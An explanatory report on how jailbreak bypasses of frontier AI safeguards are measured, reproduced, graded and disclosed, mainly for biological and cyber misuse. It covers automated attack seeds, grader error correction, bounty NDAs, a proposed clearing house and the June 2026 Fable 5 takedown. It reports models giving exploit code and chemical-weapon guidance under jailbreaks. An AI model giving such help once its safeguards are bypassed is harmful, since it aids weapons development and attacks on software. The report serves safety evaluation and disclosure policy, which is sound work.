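Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift between trials from benchmark scores:

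$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Each *B* is a new model's score on one benchmark, and each *β* is a weight estimated from earlier trials. A forecast above an agreed limit would trigger a new trial. This approach is sensible, but estimating the weights would take many comparable trials, and the few that exist used different tasks and measures. Active Site's result also shows that models can beat experts on benchmarks while giving novices little measurable help.

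METR proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months to check what the benchmarks mean. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's $2.9 million estimate for one leading set of biology benchmarks. Staffing was a larger obstacle than money, since four people spent more than a year on the trial. METR thinks teams could now work faster, but even a trial every six months would miss some models, since Mythos 5 followed Mythos Preview by only two months.

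### What to write in the uplift column

If no trial has compared people working with and without a model, a report should list the model's uplift as "not measured". Entering zero would imply that someone had looked for uplift and found none, and entering a benchmark score would imply that users gain all of the model's ability. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, measured the model's ability with its safeguards off but included no such comparison. A report based on those tests should give the scores and list uplift as "not measured".

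| Evidence available | What the report can responsibly say |
|---|---|
| No trial of any similar model | "Uplift not measured" |
| A trial of an older model | "Uplift not measured for this model", followed by the older result, its date, participants, task and safeguards |
| A trial of this model without safeguards | The result, labelled "without safeguards", with a note that a bypass would probably reduce it |
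| A trial of this model that found no significant difference | Both success rates and the largest uplift that the trial could not rule out |
| A trial of this model through a working jailbreak | The uplift for that jailbreak, task and group of people |

A developer still has to decide how strongly to protect a model whose uplift nobody has measured. METR argues that companies should build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good classifiers probably take months to develop. It considers it tolerable to wait for the next trial only if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can tighten the safeguards after release. The developer of an open-weight model cannot tighten its safeguards after release.

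## Can another team get the same result?

Other teams can check a published bypass figure in three ways. They can rerun the test with the same prompts, settings and grader, which catches mistakes in the original work. They can repeat the study using the same method but their own prompts, testers and random choices, which shows how much the result depended on luck and on who ran it. Or they can test the conclusion by another method, for example by asking human red-teamers to attack a model that resisted an automated test.

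Two careful teams can get different figures because the system, the attack, the tester and the grader can all vary. Researchers have measured how much each one changes the figures, though mostly in separate studies.

### The system changes after release

A developer can change a closed model's safeguards at any time without changing the model's name. Marshall and colleagues ran BioTIER, their test of biology refusals, on four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading. SecureBio has since started running BioTIER regularly, with results from October onwards.

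| Model | Period (2026) | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5%, then 73.5% | Within about 2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2%, then 52.3% | Within about 2 points |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2%, then 68.0% | Within about 2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9%, then 95.0% | Within about 2 points |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5%, then about 80% | Slight rise |
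| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99% both times | 37.3%, then 56.7% |

In the May and July runs, each score for hazardous prompts comes from 3,980 responses (398 prompts, each run ten times), so chance alone would rarely move it by more than about two points. Claude Opus 4.8's score stayed steady, which suggests that the test had not changed, so the other three systems almost certainly behaved differently in July. The cause is fairly clear for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because all its refusals in May came from the model and nearly all its refusals in July came from a filter outside the model.

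These changes were large enough to reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on hazardous prompts was 22 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in May and 21 points lower in July. SecureBio's May BioTIER results put the two models in the same order as FAR.AI's leaderboard, but its July results put them in the opposite order.

In the autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts when it was tested again a week later. This fits Anthropic's statement in early November that it had continued to reduce false alarms by its classifiers. SecureBio attributes both this change and the fall in Grok 4.7's score to blocks outside the model. A team that got 57% where SecureBio had published 37% might suspect that one of the tests was faulty, even though both results were correct when they were measured.

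### Two runs of the same attack

Automated attacks make random choices as they search for a prompt that works. A number called the seed determines those choices, so changing the seed changes the search. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured the effect of changing the seed by running one attack with three different seeds against a small open-weight model with no added safeguards. Each run covered the same 100 harmful requests.

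They then compared which requests had succeeded in each pair of runs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same requests succeeded in both runs, and 0 would mean no more overlap than chance. The three pairs averaged 0.62. The attack succeeded about 74% of the time, so at that correlation two runs differ on about 15 of the 100 requests. Both runs could still have a 74% success rate, because requests that succeed only in the first can balance those that succeed only in the second. The overall rate is therefore easier to reproduce than the list of requests that succeed.

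Some of this disagreement could have come from the grader. To measure this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it repeatedly on one set of responses and compared two separate groups of its verdicts. The two groups agreed at 0.93, so most of the variation came from the attack.

The model itself added a little more variation. When they sent it identical prompts again, 6.3% of its responses differed, even though they had set it to always choose the most likely next word. Tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

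These measurements come from an old, small model and general harmful requests, so the exact correlation may not hold for biology tests of current systems. They do show which kinds of result another team is likely to reproduce. In the same experiment, a separate classifier cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, a drop far too large to be explained by seeds or grading. Five of the other six safeguards left the rate between 72% and 75%, and new runs could easily rank those five differently.

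A second team also has to rebuild the attack, often from an incomplete description. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one well-known attack on one model using several reasonable setups, which differed in details such as conversation formatting and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

Matching the original settings makes published results much easier to reproduce. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks under matched conditions and got success rates that averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the reported ones. Individual attacks may have differed by more, because differences above and below the reported rates cancel out in an average. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* could not reproduce some published rates on its own selection of models, which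 it attributes to differences in models and settings and to the lack of a common definition of success.

### What an expert adds

The choice of tester can matter much more than the seed. For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues found far more universal jailbreaks among their red-teamer's 500 variants than among the 1,000 random ones.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
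|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's variants were about 12 times as likely to work on Grok 4.5 as those from the random search, and 26 times as likely to work on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random search, but only 1.7 times as many in the expert's set.

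The models ranked in the same order in the random and expert searches, apart from the tie at zero. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the random and expert success rates were also strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.93). A second team could therefore expect to find the same weak areas, but not the same number of jailbreaks. Only one person chose the expert variants, so nobody knows how much another red-teamer's count would differ. Anyone who repeats the study should use several experts and report each one's results separately.

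### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The choice of grader can change a result more than any of these factors. In an extreme example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one kind of attack had a success rate of 96.0% under a grader that looked only for refusal phrases and 2.7% under a stricter one. Many of the responses just restated the request.

FAR.AI's grader is much better than a search for refusal phrases, but it still makes mistakes. Timm and colleagues measured them by having members of their red team label 600 responses. The grader missed 23.6% of the real bypasses, including 20 of the 60 in biology (33%), and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes.

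If testers know these error rates, they can estimate the true bypass rate from the observed one. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{s - f}$$

Here *s* is the share of real bypasses that the grader catches, and *f* is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as bypasses. FAR.AI's grader catches 76.4% of real bypasses, so an observed rate of 30% becomes:

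$$\frac{0.30 - 0.023}{0.764 - 0.023} = \frac{0.277}{0.741} \approx 0.37$$

The true rate would be about 37%. If 374 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, the grader would correctly count 286 of them as successes. It would also wrongly count 14 of the 626 failures as successes, for a total of 300, or 30%.

For biology, the same observed rate of 30% becomes 45% after correction, because the grader missed a third of real bypasses in the biology sample and raised no false alarms. But that sample had only 20 failed attempts and 60 real bypasses, so the grader's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, and its true miss rate anywhere from 23% to 46%. Moving one of these rates at a time to the ends of its range gives corrected figures from 27% to 55%. Reporting only 45% would look more exact than reporting the uncorrected 30%, but it would hide most of this uncertainty.

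### When the correction is unsafe

The formula fails when the observed rate is lower than the grader's false-alarm rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that its grader misses 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 37.9% of safe ones. Across the benchmark, the grader judged 18.65% of the responses to jailbreaks unsafe. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

$$\frac{0.1865 - 0.379}{0.836 - 0.379} \approx -0.42$$

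A bypass rate of minus 42% is impossible. Even if every response had been safe, a grader with those error rates would have flagged about 38% of them. The error rates measured on the human-labelled sample therefore cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviewers of scientific papers, set such negative results to zero. Doing the same in a safety test would be dangerous, because a reader could mistake a failed correction for a perfect score.

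The formula also cannot correct an observed rate of zero when the grader has missed every bypass, because it can only turn zero into zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that found no defects in a batch of work by AI agents handling transactions, although human reviewers confirmed 23. To find bypasses the grader missed, people have to read a sample of the responses.

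The correction is also unstable when the grader is only slightly better than guessing. Suppose a grader flags 60% of real bypasses and 50% of failed attempts. The correction then divides by the difference, 0.10, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the plausible range can widen sharply in such cases.

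A grader can also be more accurate on some models than on others, so an error rate measured on one model may not hold for another. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular graders on more than five million responses and found that the gap between them varied by attack and by model, reaching 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models.

Timm and colleagues measured their grader's errors partly on older models than those they ranked. Their labelled sample included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but reviewers confirmed no real bypass of either. So nobody knows what share of bypasses the grader would miss on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, the ones with no universal jailbreaks on the leaderboard. The reviewers rechecked only the 84 responses on which the grader and the first human label disagreed. This could only remove errors from the count, so the published error rates may be slightly too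 low.

The formula corrects a rate for single responses, so testers shouldn't apply it directly to other measures. For example, they might try each request 50 times and count the model as failing if any attempt appears to succeed. With a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and independent errors, a model that never gave harmful help would still appear to fail on 69% of requests (1 − 0.977<sup>50</sup>). Beyer and colleagues recommend checking apparent successes by hand, especially for attacks that make many attempts.

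### What a repeatable report would record

A second team can allow for most of this variation if the first team writes down what it did. A repeatable report would record:

- The exact model version and the date of every run. A name such as "Gemini 3.1 Pro" covered two very different levels of protection within two months.
- The access route, such as the developer's app, its programming interface or another company's cloud service. Each can add its own filters and hidden instructions. In one of the comparisons by Beyer and colleagues, an attack succeeded 77% of the time with the model's standard instructions and 47% without them.
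- The safeguard settings, including how long the model may reason before it answers. Timm and colleagues first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning but the other two models at high, and say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.
- The number of tries per request and how the testers organised them. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one attack beat another by 32 points, then lost to it by 50 after the researchers changed both.
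- The grader, its pass mark, and its error rates for each model and attack. The report should also say what happens when the grader itself refuses to answer. This happened with 240 of about 8,000 responses in the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, and a second grader judged 167 of those to be real bypasses.
- Every failed attempt, including abandoned runs. If ten testers each spend 20 hours and one finds a jailbreak, a report of the success alone implies that it takes 20 hours. The full record shows 200 hours of work for one success.

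Most of these items reveal nothing about how to carry out an attack. The prompts and responses are more sensitive, so testers often withhold them.

### The MLCommons method

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, has gone further than most groups in turning such a list into a standard procedure. In February 2026, it published a classification of jailbreaks by how they work, with rules that assign each attack to exactly one category. Testers had often gathered attacks informally, so two teams could both report testing "common jailbreaks" when they had used almost entirely different attacks. With shared categories, they can at least state which kinds they covered.

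The benchmark that followed in October applies the whole method. Its designers sent each of 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm, to eight open-weight models, both on its own and inside jailbreaks. The main result is the "resilience gap", the rise in unsafe responses that the jailbreaks cause. It averaged 7.57 percentage points overall (from 11.08% to 18.65%) and 14.20 points for indiscriminate weapons. These figures are rough, given the grader's error rates.

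Even the choice of models follows a written rule. The designers ranked eligible models by downloads over the previous month and took the most popular, with no more than one per company in each of two size groups. Another team with the same download figures could produce the same list, and the rule prevents anyone from picking models to get a striking result.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* covers nearly everything a repeatable report needs, but only approved auditors and researchers can see the attacks, responses, software versions, dates and human labels. The public gets the scoring rules, the overall results and the grader's average error rates. The approved auditors and researchers can therefore rerun the test, but other readers have to rely on their word.

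The consortium's experience shows that repeating a test is still hard. The selection rule produced ten models, but the company hosting them soon changed its service, and two dropped out. The average gap fell from 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark to 7.57 in the new one, but MLCommons warns against reading this as progress in safety, because it had changed the models, prompts, attacks and grader. It describes the new version as a first run to find which parts of the process add the most variation, so that it can enlarge those samples next time. Biology testers could sensibly do the same before publishing small differences between models.

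The method's main limitation for biological misuse is that it has so far left out closed models. MLCommons wanted to keep control of its prompts, and some companies' terms of service may forbid this kind of testing. The benchmark therefore omits many of the most capable models and the strongest safeguards.

### Checking a closed system

With an open-weight model, another team can use the same model file and reproduce a test exactly, except for the few responses that vary by chance. With a closed system that is regularly patched, outsiders can usually repeat only the grading. If the first team shares its saved responses under suitable restrictions, a second team can grade them again and check the arithmetic. Sending the old prompts to the live system tests whatever version the developer is running that day. This helps monitor changes, but a different score does not show that the first one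 was wrong.

A successful bypass is especially hard to reproduce, because a responsible tester reports it and the developer then tries to block it. If a second tester fails with the same attack a month later, the fix may be the reason. Ideally, an independent witness confirms the result before the fix. If that isn't possible, testers can keep dated transcripts in secure storage for auditors, which *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends for evidence too sensitive to publish. Developers could do more by keeping the old version, including its filters, available to approved testers for some months.

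A second team can repeat a study from scratch on a closed system if both teams work at the same time, ideally in the same week. Both teams should also test an open-weight model that nobody can patch. If their results match on that model but differ on the closed one, the closed system probably changed between the tests or treated the two teams' accounts differently. If the results differ on both, the teams' methods are the more likely cause.

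Outsiders using another method can confirm a broad conclusion more easily than an exact figure, because the conclusion may still hold after patches change the figure. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second kind of attack on their open-weight model, using a thirtieth of the search effort. The results supported their main conclusion that no two safeguards failed on the same requests more often than two runs of one attack did. But the classifier that had let through 3% of the first attacks let through 19% of the second. Another method can therefore support a claim such as "experts can bypass this system within days" even after a patch, but it cannot confirm that the bypass rate was 3% on the day of the original test.

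## How much of a bypass result can be published?

Anyone who wants to check a bypass result needs the requests the testers made, the attack they used and the answers the model gave. In biology, all three can also help someone build a weapon. The answers may contain working instructions, and the attack can produce more of them. A reader may also be able to infer from the requests which steps experts consider most important.

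A fix by the developer removes only some of this danger. An attack loses most of its usefulness once the developer blocks it, unless it also works on another company's model or on an open-weight model, which nobody can repair. Publishing the attack after a fix may therefore be reasonable, but publishing the model's hazardous answers would still be reckless because the biological information in them remains dangerous.

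### The case for secrecy

In its safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic wrote that its most important threat model was one in which attackers could use a publicly available, highly effective universal jailbreak to get persistent guidance. A researcher who posts such a jailbreak before the developer can block it makes this possible.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want much more disclosure, but they agree that researchers should not post powerful jailbreaks on social media. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that some former members said they would use chemical or biological weapons. The disagreement is over what else developers may keep secret, how long they may keep it secret, and who decides.

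### What bounty participants sign

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders who find universal jailbreaks for biology, but only if they first sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 per jailbreak. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak ("even resolved ones"), the test questions, how the classifiers work or anything about the models they tested. Anthropic may publish their submissions indefinitely for research and related purposes.

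OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, announced in April 2026, offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all five of its biology questions. Its NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. The programme still requires an NDA, but the July announcement does not describe what the NDA covers.

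Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main complaint about these contracts is therefore accurate. A participant who reports a jailbreak cannot tell the public that it existed, even after it is fixed. They add that the contracts do not clearly allow a participant to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

These terms also affect how much a bounty result proves, because the developer decides which failures to make public. Anthropic has published detailed counts from several bounties, including the successful attacks, but it could stop doing so. The terms may also keep skilled attackers away. One user of the forum Hacker News wrote of OpenAI's bounty that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few forum comments don't show how many people refuse to sign, but each capable attacker who refuses makes the lack of a winner weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

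Developers also grade the submissions themselves. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are, and reserves "sole criteria and discretion" over what counts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack. The charge of secrecy is slightly overstated in Anthropic's case, since its research papers explain how it graded past bounties, but outsiders still cannot use the current rubric to check the grade of a particular submission.

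They want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for a biosecurity expert to apply, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled that expert, its leadership would have to sign off and the case would appear in published statistics. The appeal seems easier to introduce than the public rubric, because a rubric listing the details that make an answer valuable would show an attacker what to look for. Developers might therefore have to limit the full version to vetted experts.

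### Reporting a jailbreak without joining a bounty

Researchers who will not sign, or whom the developer does not accept, have few other ways to report a biology jailbreak. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and invites researchers to apply to its private campaigns. Anthropic also excludes them from its public security bounty, but gives an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that there is no safe route outside the bounties is therefore too strong in Anthropic's case, although the email address comes with no promise of a reply, grade or deadline.

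An address for reporting jailbreaks is of little use if nobody replies. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Futurism reports that two researchers, Fire and Rokach, had a similar experience when they warned several developers about a universal jailbreak. Some did not reply, and others said that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bounty programs.

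Google leaves jailbreaks out of its reward programme. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs people instead to the feedback buttons inside Google's products, because these capture details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model over the long term. Google also told researchers that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

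The point about details is a good one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text, while developers also need the version and the access route. But a form could ask for both. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons, they could mark one response as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it, and they got no acknowledgement. They also dispute that repairs must be slow, since some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

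They suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason. If they are right, a partial remedy is SecureBio's proposal to give legal protection to developers that submit their models to independent testing and fix the risks it identifies.

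### What partial disclosure lets outsiders check

Testers can publish part of a result, or show all of it to a few people.

| What the testers release | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and rates, without prompts | The arithmetic, the sample size and whether the conclusion follows | That the requests were dangerous and the grading was right |
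| A general description, after an embargo | The kind of attack, and how long the developer took to fix it | That the fix also stops close variations |
| Everything, to affected developers and governments | Only what the recipients announce | The recipients' tests and their summary |
| Everything, to an independent grader | That someone other than the developer judged the severity | The grader's skill and independence |
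| Everything, to a clearing house | How often each company's models fail, how badly, and how quickly it repairs them | That researchers report most of what they find |

Developers have little reason to withhold bypass totals, which don't reveal the methods used. If a figure might draw attackers to a poorly protected model, delaying publication briefly while the developer fixes the safeguards would remove most of that risk.

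Embargoes come from software security, where the finder of a flaw traditionally waited a few months before publishing but could warn other affected companies in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cautiously adapt this practice in an NDA that would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, but would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential. It would also let researchers notify governments and other affected developers at any time.

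The publication deadline puts pressure on a company that would otherwise do nothing. It is also the riskiest part of the proposal, because even a general description of an unrepaired universal jailbreak could help a skilled person rebuild it. For biology, if the company misses the deadline, researchers could report the jailbreak to a government instead of publishing it, which would keep some of the pressure without helping attackers.

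Anthropic already accepts looser terms for cybersecurity than for biology. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, though they are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats the two fields differently because it came under outside pressure over cybersecurity, not because of the severity of the risk. Biology does give more reason for caution, since software companies can patch a flaw that a model reveals faster than anyone can improve human immunity. That justifies withholding the answers and perhaps the attack, but it does not explain why a participant may not say that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it.

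Private sharing can produce rigorous tests that the public never sees. Anthropic says it had daily contact with US and British government testers during critical phases of their work on its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to exchange information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the members actively share information.

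### A clearing house

Someone who wants to report a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to find the right contact at each company and fill in a different form each time. The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues studied had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Nine allowed public disclosure, but these include forms that Anthropic and OpenAI use for software vulnerabilities, so the count is not evidence that a researcher could publicly disclose a biology jailbreak.

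Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws, arranged repairs with every affected company and published advisories afterwards, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar central body for AI that would check who is submitting, grade each jailbreak on one rubric, notify all affected developers and governments at once, and pay the finder from a developer-supported fund. For each model, it would also publish the number of jailbreaks, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. These statistics would be especially useful because each company now reports bounty results separately, under its own rules.

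The idea predates the current dispute. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called for shared reporting systems and legal protection for researchers. Myers reported for Stanford University that Longpre and Appel's team was discussing a pilot "Disclosure Coordination Center" with partners.

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues designed after consulting 49 experts, is a first step. It is an open-source website where anyone can create a standard report by filling in one form with six required fields. They can keep the report or send it to several developers, databases and coordinators at once, including CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC staff review the report and contact the affected companies if they think it warrants action. They can also give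 the flaw a public identification number, as they do for software flaws.

The flaw-reporting site described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) opened in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Reports about biology would also need stricter handling than most, because everyone who receives a full report has a copy of any hazardous answer in it. A clearing house should probably send the attack to all affected developers but show the answers only to a few cleared specialists. Public advisories are also less useful for closed models than for other software, because users have no update to install.

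### How a disputed bypass took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one bypass was, and had no common scale for measuring severity. The bypass concerned cybersecurity, not biology. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded counterpart of Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that two days later, Amazon told officials its researchers had got past the model's safeguards.

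A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without explaining the threat. An export-control order at 5:21 p.m. then barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

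Neither side denied that Amazon's researchers had used a bypass to get information out of the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access.

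The government and Anthropic seem to have been judging different things. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos, which suggests that the government was worried about everything the safeguards held back. Anthropic was judging what this particular bypass had released. The evidence relevant to their disagreement was how much the bypassed model could do that other tools could not. Neither a bypass rate nor a score for the model's full ability would have resolved it.

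Anthropic then tested this, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned that Amazon's researchers also got code showing how to exploit one flaw. Every model in the retest, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Her opinion is useful outside evidence, though Anthropic chose whom to ask.

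The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary coding more often. Anthropic says that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public has only the company's one-sentence account of that assessment, as is typical when results are shared privately.

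### The cyber severity scale

After the episode, Anthropic published an early draft of the severity scale it is developing with other companies. This Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Testers add up scores for four things:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for work at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
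- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn a known technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

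The total sets a minimum. Graders can raise the level, for example if no repair is possible soon, but cannot lower it.

The scale is promising because it combines how easily attackers can use a bypass with what they gain from it. Severity on this scale changes over time, so a score needs a date, just as a bypass rate does. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. Publishing a secret technique also changes its score, since it makes the technique easy to obtain.

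The scale's weak point is capability gain, because a zero there overrides every other factor. Anthropic's own retest suggests that Amazon's bypass would rate CJS-0. That may well be correct, but Anthropic is the company under scrutiny, and it both ran the comparison and led the drafting of the scale. An independent grader should at least choose the existing tools used for comparison. The rule also lets one careless developer lower everyone's scores. If a rival's unguarded model already gives the same help, jailbreaking a well-guarded model counts as no gain, even though both companies have a problem to fix.

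The scale also does not specify what a government should do at each level. Anthropic has promised to start emergency measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, but there is no agreement on which score would justify taking a model offline.

### No equivalent for biology

No developer or public body appears to have published a comparable scale for biological jailbreaks. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for severity scales in other fields with catastrophic risks and suggested that a rubric could draw on BioTIER. BioTIER sorts requests into tiers by how hazardous they are, but it does not score how much a jailbreak adds or how easily it spreads.

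Some of the cyber scale would transfer easily to biology. Testers could judge discoverability the same way, and bounties already measure breadth. Capability gain is much harder to measure. Anthropic could check Amazon's result in days by giving the same code to other models and seeing whether they found the flaws. Nobody can safely check a dangerous biological answer by carrying it out, and trials with human participants take months. SecureBio expects biological danger to emerge gradually as uplift increases, without one clear threshold.

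A first biological scale would therefore have to rely on experts comparing the jailbroken model's answers with what the internet and other available models provide. They could grade in broad bands and record their disagreements. SecureBio warns that without agreed ways to measure biological risk, officials could improvise again as they did with Fable 5, this time in a field where they understand the danger less well.
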